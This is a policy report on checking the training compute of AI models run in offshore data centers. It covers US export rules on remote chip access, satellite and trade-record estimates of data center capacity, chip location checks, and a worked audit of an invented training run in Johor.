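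The limit is low by any of these conversions. If INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia are B200s, they would come to about 83 million TPP, seven times the limit. BIS guidance from May 2025 recommended closer scrutiny of data centers above 10 megawatts, but 758 H100s, roughly the limit, draw only about one megawatt.

### Whose computing power counts

The law firms also differ on how to add up the total. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) applies the limit to the computing power of one covered company, whereas WilmerHale applies it to the combined access of all covered companies at a site. If two unrelated Chinese customers each rented 200 B200s in the same building, each would have 7.2 million TPP and together they would have 14.4 million, so they would exceed the limit only on WilmerHale's reading.

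Spreading the chips over several buildings does not avoid the limit if the buildings are "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and workloads as a single whole. A digital connection is enough to link them. But if a customer trained a model for a month at one site and then carried it on hard drives to another, the operators could argue that the sites were never linked.

The rule also covers indirect access. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a license may be necessary when a data center rents to a customer from an unrestricted country and that customer trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. The Singapore developer in the Johor case could fall under the rule. Its 10,000 H100s have 158 million TPP, 13 times the limit, so the operator would need legal advice if the developer also sold its model to a bank in Shanghai.

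Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the covered customers more broadly than other firms' accounts do, including any owned or controlled by people or entities in D:5 countries. That could include a company headquartered in Singapore with a controlling shareholder in Beijing. The difference may arise because, in the quoted passages of the rule, the license requirement refers to headquarters and ultimate parents, while the instructions for customer checks refer to ownership and control, so a seller would be wise to ask about both.

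One exclusion covers computing that serves only a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that picks the next video in an app. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate new content do not qualify, so ByteDance could rent chips under the exclusion to rank videos but not to train a language model. The two uses may be hard to distinguish from outside the data center. BIS would learn from an honest report where the chips are and who uses them, but confirming their purpose would require the job schedules.

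### What chip sellers have to find out

A seller can comply only if it knows who rents the chips from its customer. Under Note 3 to the new section, the seller should therefore collect information on the data center's checks on its own customers, including whether people or companies from Macau or the D:5 countries directly or indirectly own or control any of them. The seller must be able to provide this information. If the data center will not or cannot supply enough of it, the seller is legally presumed to know of a prohibited use unless it resolves the doubt before the sale.

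This presumption could be more useful to a verifier than the license requirement. The Malaysian operator in Johor can ignore a letter from the AI Office, but if it ignores its chip supplier's questions, it may get no more chips. It also cannot easily cite customer confidentiality, since being unable to answer has the same effect as refusing. An operator that already has all the chips it wants has less reason to answer.

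However, the seller keeps the answers on file, and BIS sees them only if it asks or if they accompany a license application. The answers also cover ownership more than use. To show that the Singapore developer is not a covered company, the operator has to explain who owns the developer, but not how many chips it rents.

A seller that ships without a license must tell the recipient that any later switch to restricted use needs BIS authorization. WilmerHale notes that the license requirement applies to anyone who possesses the hardware, including a data center operator that had no part in importing it, and that American-owned operators are not exempt. If the Singapore company's lease ended and a Chinese developer took over the 10,000 H100s, the operator would need a license even though the chips had not moved.

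### Rentals that began before the rule

Data centers that already provided this much computing to covered companies have 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. If operators comply, their applications would give the US government its first official list of large Chinese rentals abroad. But WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which prohibition such a license would lift or define the "significant" computing power that requires one, though BIS seems to mean the 12 million limit.

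BIS also says many of these rentals were illegal all along. Since November 2023, section 744.23 has required a license for advanced chips exported "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another D:5 country. BIS now reads this to include chips for a data center where such a company remotely uses more than half the computing power. It advises companies that violated the requirement to submit a voluntary self-disclosure.

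The older requirement had itself been in doubt. Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* explains that a January 2025 rule moved part of it to another section, which BIS then announced it would not enforce. Any self-disclosures could describe past training runs whose detailed telemetry no longer exists. But an operator that believed it was renting legally has little reason to report itself on the basis of an interpretation that BIS published three years later.

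### The five-country license and the monthly reports

The rule separately requires a license for advanced chips sent to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS sees a higher risk that buyers in these countries will pass chips on to prohibited users, and the Secretary of Commerce can add other countries to the list. When reviewing applications, BIS considers how well the destination's own export controls work and how closely its government cooperates on enforcement.

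The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has leverage over the host government. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the department may impose import restrictions, among other measures, on countries that tolerate evasion. It also reports that Malaysia's trade minister announced in November that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. If Malaysia follows through, its government will have monthly or yearly energy figures that the American rule does not require.

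Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States don't need the five-country license, provided that the supplier reports the transactions to BIS every month. Under section 743.10, each report must give:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the ultimate destination and any additional end users
- the product name, stock number and export classification
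- the TPP, the quantity and the transaction date

The reports are due by the first business day of the following month. Other buyers, such as the Malaysian operator, have to apply for a license instead. BIS would therefore have a regular record of American companies' purchases and separate applications for everyone else's.

### From a license file to a compute figure

These records provide the first two terms of the hardware formula, the number of chips and their peak speed, but not utilization or the length of a training run. Suppose a monthly report shows that an American cloud company received 10,000 B200s in Johor. Their combined peak speed is 2.25 × 10^19 FLOP per second at 16 bits, so in thirty days they could perform at most 5.8 × 10^25 operations. At the usual utilization of 20% to 60%, the total would be between 1.2 × 10^25 and 3.5 × 10^25 if all the chips worked on one model throughout,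 but the report would not show whether they were training a model or answering customers' questions.

| Record | What it shows | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| License application for rentals above the limit | The covered customer and the capacity it wants | How much it used, and for what |
| Seller's file on customer checks | Who owns the data center's customers | Chips per customer, dates and utilization |
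| License application for one of the five countries | How many chips are going where, and to whom | Who rents them later |
| Monthly report on an American buyer | The same, after each month's transactions | Who rents them later, unless listed as an end user |
| Report on a recommender system | The declared purpose | Whether the declaration is true |

The license and shipping records are therefore best for catching a false chip count. If the Singapore company said it had rented 5,000 chips at a site that had received only 3,000, the records would contradict it. BIS could also require monthly chip-hours and energy readings for each large customer as a condition of a license, but the rule does not generally require this.

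European officials have no right to see US export-license files. US law keeps license applications confidential unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that releasing them is in the national interest, so the AI Office would have to persuade the US government that verifying a compute figure for the EU justifies an exception. The AI Office could instead ask the developer or operator for a copy of any application it submitted. Either may share its application if its contracts allow.

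### The 2025 diffusion rule and the approved data centers

The November rule also abolished a broader system that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced a worldwide license requirement for the most advanced chips, sorted countries into tiers, and controlled the export of certain model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before companies would have had to comply, that it would not enforce the framework.

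The framework's worldwide scope was its main advantage for checking compute reports. A cluster in Norway would have appeared in American license files unless an exception applied. Under the 2026 rule, a Norwegian data center that rents only to a Singapore company with no Chinese ties needs no license. However, the framework's exemption for small orders let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a license. That is more than twice the present limit, although the old limit applied to the chips a customer bought and the present one applies to the computing power that covered companies can use.

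The framework would also have relied on approved data centers. Under the Data Center Validated End User program, which BIS created in 2024, an operator could apply for general approval and then receive chips without a license for each shipment. In return, it had to report regularly and accept on-site reviews by American officials. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the 2025 framework split the program into two kinds of approval, both with security conditions. "Universal" approval let a company build in many countries but limited how much of its AI computing power it could place in each region, while "national" approval capped the number of chips for each country.

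On-site reviews would have suited the verification of offshore training better than anything in the November rule, because an operator had to agree to them before it received the chips. A reviewer in the building could have compared the number of chips with the customer list and asked to see job schedules. But the reviews were meant to ensure that nobody diverted or misused the chips, so even an approved operator could have objected that a customer's training compute was outside their scope.

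The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has removed the data center Validated End User program but kept the general one, so it still has a legal model for approving operators in exchange for access.

### Conditions for China and the Gulf

A separate rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026), created a way to export some chips to China itself, the best known being Nvidia's H200. BIS will consider applications case by case if the exporter meets conditions that include independent laboratory testing of the chips and customer checks to prevent unauthorized remote access. Exporters may not send China more than half the volume that American customers receive.

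According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the applicant must report how many of the chips it has shipped to users in the United States and certify that sales to China will not delay American orders. BIS therefore learns a good deal about supply. It collects information about the Chinese buyer to keep others from using the chips, but none of the listed conditions concerns how much training the buyer does with them.

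The United States approves companies in advance to receive advanced chips in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). A rule that took effect on July 10, 2026 moved the UAE into a more favorable export-control group. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) says BIS justified this partly by the UAE's commitments to protect American technology. Advanced chips still need a license unless they go to an "Approved Entity". Akin Gump's *BIS Upgrades the UAE from Country Group D to Country Group A* points out that the text of the July rule created this exemption only for a less powerful class of chips, while the preamble dealt with the most powerful ones.

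Holland & Knight therefore lists the Emirates among the countries with a license requirement under the November rule, while most other summaries mention only the five. BIS probably had to restate the requirement because it was abolishing the worldwide one, which had covered the most powerful chips in the Emirates. For an approved company, BIS no longer receives an application with each shipment, so what it learns about a site such as Stargate UAE depends on the commitments behind the approval.

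Saudi Arabia has no comparable list of approved entities. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized Humain and the Emirati company G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements. Its announcement did not specify those requirements, so an outside verifier cannot tell whether the reports cover customers and power use or only where the chips are. The AI Office would have to ask the US government what the reports contain before relying on them.

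### End-use checks and the Megaspeed case

BIS can also conduct an end-use check, in which an American official visits the buyer to confirm that the goods are at the location listed in the paperwork and that the buyer uses them as declared. The visit requires the host government's cooperation. The official can count servers and compare serial numbers, which makes the chip count in the hardware formula much more reliable.

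Few officials are available to inspect foreign data centers. In 2023, a single American export control officer was responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and had to check every other kind of controlled product as well as chips. Even a much larger staff would have trouble visiting each data center in Johor often enough to notice when a tenant changes. Electronic checks of a chip's location might save some visits, but they would not identify the user.

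Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, illustrates this problem. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the company had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia products, and that the Commerce Department was investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies get around the export controls. Nvidia said it had visited Megaspeed's sites and found no sign that anyone had diverted the chips. According to The Vanguard USA, which relays a TechCrunch report, the US government has reportedly wanted to put the company on a restrictive list. The public allegations do not establish that Megaspeed broke the law.

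If Nvidia described its visits accurately, they are good evidence that the chips had not left the buildings. They are poor evidence of who used the chips remotely, because an inspector would need login records and invoices to find that out. The new rule should make remote users easier to identify, since Megaspeed's suppliers now have to ask who its customers are and who owns them.

### Whether BIS has the authority

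BIS had told cloud companies for years that providing computing power was a service outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It then supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend its authority to remote access through the cloud, but Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale concludes that it is unclear whether BIS has the statutory power for every part of the November rule.

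BIS argues that it regulates both the chips and what people do with them. In its view, an operator that starts renting to a Chinese company changes the end use of hardware that was always under American control, so the new rule logically extends the old ones. The argument seems sound for a new shipment, because the seller asks for a license to move goods and BIS may take their intended use into account. It is weaker for chips that have been in Johor since 2024, where the only new event is a rental contract between two foreign companies. BIS's support for the bill also makes it harder to claim that it already had this power.

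A court may not decide the question soon. Congress has exempted BIS's export-control decisions from most of the ordinary rules for challenging federal agencies, so a company might have to wait until BIS penalized it and then raise the point in its defense. If BIS eventually lost, the monthly reports and the five-country license would probably survive because they concern shipments of goods. But the government would lose the applications from operators that had changed their customers, which are its best official source on who rents what.

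### Where the customers go instead

Some Chinese developers may respond by training on Chinese chips, for which no American seller keeps records. BIS warned in May 2025 that anyone who uses Huawei's Ascend chips, even outside the United States, risks violating American rules, but it would still learn little about a cluster of Ascend chips in Hangzhou. The reported delays at Zhipu in late November suggest that Chinese companies had no ready substitute. That could change if Huawei makes more chips, so the first weeks are a poor guide to 2028.

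Chinese companies can also rent chips in the United States. National Law Review notes that the rule applies only to data centers abroad, so a Chinese company can still rent 10,000 B200s in Texas without a license under section 744.24. This would help an American verifier, because an American subpoena or warrant could reach the job schedules, power meters and operator's staff, but that also gives Chinese developers a reason to avoid renting there. Without the customer-identification rule proposed in 2024, the operator in Texas has a weaker duty to find out who owns its customer than a seller of chips to Johor does.

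### Whether a ban would hide more than it stops

Supporters of open rental argue that it gives the US government more information than a ban would. A Chinese developer that rents from a Singaporean operator leaves contracts, invoices and telemetry with a company that has no stake in hiding them. If the developer can't rent, it may buy smuggled chips and train in Inner Mongolia, where outsiders have no records.

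This argument is weakened by the fact that the records were of little use to the US government while rental was unrestricted. Nobody had to send them to BIS, and the public learned about INF Tech's chips in Indonesia from a newspaper. Under a license requirement, an applicant has to name its customer and describe the capacity, so BIS will get this information if operators expect it to approve some applications. If BIS refuses nearly all of them, operators will stop applying, and BIS will learn about as much as it would under a ban.

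The limit also allows large rentals to go unreported if they are split across sites. A Chinese customer that rents 330 B200s in one data center stays below 12 million TPP, so the operator need not report the customer. Ten such rentals at unconnected sites would give the customer 3,300 chips. It could not easily combine them for one large training run without linking the sites, but it could use them to generate synthetic training data, which needs little communication between chips and which the EU counts toward a model's total training compute.

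## Estimating a run from outside the data center

Even if the developer, the operator and the Malaysian government all refuse to help, and the U.S. government will not share its license files, a verifier can still examine overhead images of the Johor site, read what companies and utilities have published, and trace chips through trade records. This evidence can usually prove that the site exists and often supports the claim that it could have trained the model, but it rarely settles whether it did, so the verifier should keep these three claims separate.

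### From cooling equipment to chips

AI chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes it is usually outdoors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* argues that this makes large sites hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts estimate the number of chips from a photograph.

They first learn of a site from news reports, company announcements or freshly cleared land in free satellite images. To tell a data center from a warehouse, they look for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They then buy sharper images, ideally with pixels of 30 centimeters or less, and count the fans. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products converts the number and size of the fans into cooling capacity. Two formulas do the rest:

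IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

IT power is the electricity the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. The last two factors allow for server parts other than AI chips and for the building's other computing equipment. With Epoch's IT overhead of 1.14, the 10,000 H100s in the Johor case would need about 14.5 megawatts.

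Epoch AI usually has to infer the type of chip from what the site's owner probably bought a few months earlier, and its estimate of computing capacity depends heavily on that guess. Its *DayOne Nusajaya*, which covers the largest known site in Johor, estimates about 680 H100-equivalents per megawatt for the two oldest buildings and about 1,300 for the four newest, which it assumes have newer chips. At a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, the figure is below 500. A verifier who knew only the megawatts could be wrong about the computing capacity by a factor of two or three.

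Images can also show whether a building is operating. Satellites record each color at a slightly different moment, so a spinning fan leaves colored fringes. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses those fringes, condensed vapor above the cooling towers and cars parked outside to date the start of operations in Inner Mongolia. In March 2026 Epoch saw a crane still over one of the buildings and no vapor above it, so it did not count that building until May. Epoch sometimes adds thermal images taken by drones, but flying a drone near a data center may require the host country's permission. None of these signs would show whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions.

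### How accurate the estimates are

The best test of Epoch's cooling model is a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit listed the towers' water flow, which converts to almost exactly the same capacity. Epoch's estimate was also nearly exact in the one other case with a disclosed cooling capacity. Where Epoch had only a weaker reference value, such as a power figure based on the number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that value.

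These results somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because Epoch tuned the model on the reference data. Epoch more cautiously estimates that 80% of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Analysts can make large errors when they misidentify equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

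Power estimates are more reliable when they draw on several sources. Epoch had six estimates of the total power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. It had less to compare in Johor. DayOne reported 390 megawatts in service there in January 2026, but that figure included older buildings and a second campus, so it cannot confirm Epoch's estimate of 240 megawatts for the six buildings Epoch counted. Epoch's present figure of 473 megawatts is partly a forecast, because its analysts saw the last four buildings nearly complete in April and assumed they would be fully running six months later.

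Expert estimators can disagree even about famous sites. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch ranks Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the first to reach one gigawatt, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth. Outsiders cannot easily find out why because SemiAnalysis sells its model privately. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says that Epoch publishes its method but does not explain in detail how to read the satellite images.

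All these comparisons concern power or cooling. They do not test whether anyone can estimate the compute of a training run from outside.

### Grid papers, planning files and company disclosures

American local governments often publish permits online. A data center's air-quality permit lists its backup generators, and their combined capacity is often close to the site's peak power demand, though the largest AI sites increasingly install much less backup capacity. Other countries vary widely in what they publish, and some publish nothing.

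In Malaysia, companies announce some of these facts themselves. W.Media's *Empyrion Digital launches 200MW data center in Johor* reports that the national utility allocated 145 megawatts to Empyrion's new campus, with power due from September 2026 at the earliest. If the company keeps total power below 1.4 times IT power, as it aims to, the allocation would support at least about 100 megawatts of computing equipment. A verifier can check a satellite estimate against such an allocation, but the site may draw less power than it is allocated. Renewable energy contracts don't show actual use either. DayOne's contracts, described in AAP's *DayOne Secures Over 1GW Renewable Energy in Malaysia in Landmark TNB Partnership*, cover more than one gigawatt, which is more than twice the IT power that Epoch finds at Nusajaya.

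Company disclosures are the best outside source for chip types. YTL Power named the chips in its Johor data center (Nvidia's GB200s) and the month it began operating, according to W.Media's *YTL Power completes Nvidia-powered AI data centre in Johor* (2025). The company did not name its customers, saying only that they included "global hyperscalers". Accounts and stock-market filings may also show how much revenue comes from one customer, as DayOne's did. A disclosed lease is even more useful if it names the tenant, the capacity and the dates, because photographs cannot identify the tenant. However, a lease does not show how the tenant used the chips.

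### Customs and shipping records

Trade records can show which chips entered a country and who imported them. In a September report, C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, combined Chinese government procurement records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. It searched the records for restricted Nvidia models by name, followed the importers and exporters from one shipment to the next, and looked up who owned those companies.

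C4ADS found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought in about six months. At the same price per chip, roughly $30,000, the 50 shipments would have contained about 440 chips. By one uncertain estimate, smugglers brought more than 450,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If that is roughly right, the shipments C4ADS traced account for about one in a thousand of those chips.

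C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the volume, since it counted only chips that the documents named and would have missed a shipment declared as "computer parts". The records it found were not always reliable either. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that records of some valuable shipments listed no weight or freight cost and had suspiciously round import values. Chips can also cross a border several times for testing, so adding up shipments may count the same chip more than once.

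Importers may matter more than smugglers for offshore training. C4ADS cites press reports that Megaspeed, the Singapore chip rental company, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. A total that large shows that a company had enough chips for a very large training run, but not which buildings the chips ended up in or which customers rented them.

### What the developer has published about the model

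If a developer releases its model's weights, anyone can count the parameters. To use the formula based on parameters and tokens, a verifier then needs only the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters crosses the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP at about 16.7 trillion tokens, so if a technical paper reports 20 trillion, the model would be above the threshold wherever the developer trained it. The verifier should check whether the paper's figure includes repeated passes over the data, because a developer that goes through 5 trillion tokens four times has trained on 20 trillion.

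Calculating compute from a developer's paper is the only outside method that estimates the training run directly rather than the data center. Its evidence is also the easiest to falsify, because the developer writes the paper. Developers who expect an inquiry can omit the token count, but their old papers, talks and job advertisements may still contradict what they report later.

### How a chip's reply time limits its distance

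Another source of evidence is the chip itself. In a ping-based location check, a server at a known place sends a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored on it, and the server measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so:

maximum distance = reply time × speed of light ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply 2 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is within 300 kilometers of the server. It could be in Johor but not in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometers away. The true distance is normally well below this limit, because signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and the equipment adds delays. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, since a busy network can also delay replies from a nearby chip.

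*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that location checks would be less precise than GPS but harder to falsify, and that software alone could provide them fairly cheaply. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reports that, of five kinds of check compared, only physical inspections and ping-based checks were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. He and his colleagues also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any of them. He still says that ping-based checks have serious limitations.

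Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip could potentially extract its key, and another machine might then answer in the chip's place. They propose recognizing each chip by small physical differences in its hardware, and in small tests they correctly identified up to 100% of chips.

Internet addresses are a less reliable guide to a chip's location than reply times. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports that the security firm Lava found 32 B300s through monitoring pages that their owners had left open to the internet. The addresses pointed to China, but Lava cautioned that the owners could have routed traffic through China from elsewhere. Nearly 60% of the more than 12,000 chips in Lava's worldwide sample were idle when it looked. The sample is not representative, but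 it is a reason not to assume that installed chips are in use.

#### Nvidia's software

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software already monitors more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery, according to Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The software's location feature measures delays in communication with Nvidia's servers, according to a Reuters report cited in The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or punish violations.

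The software's other data may interest a verifier more. Nvidia says a program on each server sends readings of power, temperature and utilization to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia, which did not train the model, could therefore hold copies of some of a Johor neocloud's telemetry outside Malaysia. It has promised to help the US government check the identity and location of chips, but has not promised to share utilization data with foreign regulators. The software can also confirm cryptographically that a chip is genuine and unaltered, but only for Blackwell and newer chips, so not for the H100s in the Johor case.

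#### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of location check. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported on December 4 that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to include the act in the annual defense bill. Congress had not yet passed that bill or released its final text.

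The committee's version of the bill, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on advanced chips that companies export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country. Chips already in Johor that stay with the same owner would probably not need one. The department could choose ping-based checks, but it could also settle for periodic inspections or, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), statements by the companies themselves. Rehman rightly objects that inspections should be random or at short notice, since an operator that knows the date can move chips beforehand. A company's own statement would be weaker evidence than even a scheduled inspection.

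Supporters of the Chip Security Act deny that it would let Washington disable chips. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause stating that nothing in the bill requires a kill switch or geofencing. The semiconductor industry's association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking, but put nothing in writing. Nvidia's announcement about Fleet Intelligence makes his account more plausible.

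Even a perfect location check would not show whether a chip is being used to train a model. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Its location and reply time would be the same in both cases. Regular checks on every chip could still provide a reliable chip count for each site, which would be much better than a count based on fans.

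### Why capacity is a ceiling and not a measurement

Suppose the 10,000 H100s in the Johor case stood on a campus the size of DayOne's at Nusajaya, which Epoch credits with 584,000 H100-equivalents. At full speed on 8-bit numbers, the whole campus could perform in thirty days:

584,000 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10^27 FLOP

The power estimate could easily be too low by a factor of 1.4, so a careful verifier would raise the ceiling on training compute to about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. The developer reported 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The ceiling is consistent with that report but can't confirm it, because it would also be consistent with a true figure of 2 × 10^25 FLOP or with no training at all.

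A low upper limit on a site's compute is more informative than a high one. A building with one megawatt of IT power holds about 690 H100s, which could perform at most 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP in thirty days. If a developer claimed to have trained a model there with 10^25 FLOP in a month, either the claim would be false or the run would have used other chips as well. Dated images can also rule out a site if they show that the building had no roof when training began.

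| Claim | Outside evidence that supports it | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The site exists | Satellite images, power and building approvals, company announcements | The building may hold ordinary servers |
| The site could have trained the model | Megawatts, chip types, import records, location checks, signs of operation on the right dates | Another tenant may have had the chips |
| The site did train the model | A statement by the developer, a lease for those dates, insiders with direct knowledge | The lease may have been for inference, and the developer or insiders may be wrong |

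The evidence for the third claim comes from people and documents, and more images do not strengthen it much. In the dispute over Kimi K3, for example, nobody publicly linked the training run to a specific building.

### Small, shared and scattered sites

Outside observation works best for the largest sites. Epoch estimates that its database covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2026, with a plausible range of 30% to 78%, and says that many sites below 100 megawatts may be missing. A cluster of 2,300 B200s, about the size of the one INF Tech used in Indonesia, needs only about 5 megawatts but could reach the EU threshold in about nine weeks. Some large sites are also hard to spot, since Amazon's standard buildings can house tens of thousands of its own AI chips with no obvious fans outside.

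Estimating a run from outside is also difficult when the developer shares a building with other users. The developer's 14.5 megawatts would be about 3% of the IT power at Nusajaya, far less than the error in the estimate for the whole campus. An analyst counting fans would probably not notice if the developer doubled its cluster or shut it down. Epoch acknowledges that it sometimes does not know who uses a site, or how much of it they use, even with a perfect analysis of the site.

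Training across several sites undermines the ceiling, because the verifier would have to add up every site the developer could reach, including any she has not found. A developer can use the sites one after another or all at once. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a contractor's blog post, relays a claim that a Chinese network linking 40 cities achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data center. That figure needs independent confirmation. A run spread across countries would have to cross networks that no single company or government controls. If such runs become practical, a developer could rent 5 megawatts in each of six countries, and each site would look from above like any other small data center.

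## A worked audit of one offshore training run

The following case is invented. A developer in Tokyo sells a language model in the EU and reports to the AI Office that training took 8 × 10^24 FLOP, 20% below the threshold. It trained the model in Johor on 4,000 B200 chips reserved for 60 days, from June 1 to July 30, 2026. The data center's operator is the Malaysian subsidiary of an American cloud company. It sold the developer a managed training service, so it has a record of every job. In a technical paper, the developer gives the model's size as 120 billion active parameters and the training data as 15 trillion tokens. The AI Office opens its inquiry in October. By then, the operator has deleted the detailed telemetry but kept hourly averages.

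### Three estimates that disagree

With the B200's 16-bit peak of 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second, the two standard formulas give:

4,000 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 5.18 million seconds ≈ 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP at full speed

6 × 120 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP

| Figure | FLOP | Utilization it implies over 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's report | 8 × 10^24 | 17% |
| The EU threshold | 10^25 | 21% |
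| The published model size | 1.08 × 10^25 | 23% |
| The chips at an assumed 35% | 1.6 × 10^25 | 35% |

A utilization of 17% can be genuine, although it looks suspicious because it is below the usual range of 20% to 60%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run on B300s, which have the same 16-bit peak. Utilization reached 21% when the run was going smoothly and averaged 18% once slow restarts were included. On the Johor cluster, those rates would give 9.8 × 10^24 and 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, both below the threshold.

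The verifier should also check which servers the developer rented. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) gives a higher peak, 2.5 × 10^15, for the version of the chip that Nvidia sells in racks of 72. With those chips, the reported figure would imply only 15% utilization. The 4,000 chips divide evenly into servers of eight but not into racks of 72, which suggests that the developer rented ordinary eight-chip servers. The invoice should confirm this.

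In a study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues compared the two formulas for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They suggest combining the results with a geometric mean, which here would give 1.3 × 10^25. Combining them here would be a mistake, because the 35% is the verifier's assumption and would by itself push the result over the threshold.

The more telling conflict is between the developer's report and the developer's own paper. The paper's figures give a compute total 35% above the reported one, which exceeds the 30% error the Commission accepts. For the report to be right, the developer must have trained on about 11.1 trillion tokens, not 15 trillion. The verifier therefore mainly needs to establish how many tokens the model processed.

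### The electricity check

The AI Act requires the developer's documentation to include the model's known or estimated energy consumption. To judge that figure, the verifier needs to know roughly what 4,000 working chips would use. She has no measurements for B200 servers in a training run of this size, so she scales up from older ones:

- *Chip.* Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026), in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, give the B200's rated power as 1,000 watts.
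- *Server.* Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, studied eight-chip servers rated at 10.2 kilowatts, about 1.8 times the rating of the chips alone. Assuming the same ratio, a server with eight B200s would be rated at 14.6 kilowatts.
- *Actual draw.* Even in demanding training, the H100 servers averaged no more than 76% of their rating. The same share here is 11.1 kilowatts.
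- *Cooling and losses.* The building as a whole uses an assumed 1.4 times as much electricity as its computing equipment, the limit that Empyrion aims for in Johor.

500 servers × 11.1 kilowatts ≈ 5.55 megawatts

5.55 megawatts × 1,440 hours ≈ 8,000 megawatt-hours for the servers

8,000 × 1.4 ≈ 11,200 megawatt-hours for the building's share

If the verifier used rated power instead, she would expect the servers to use 10,500 megawatt-hours and might wrongly conclude that the chips had been idle for weeks. Newkirk and colleagues found errors of 27% to 37% in estimates based on rated power.

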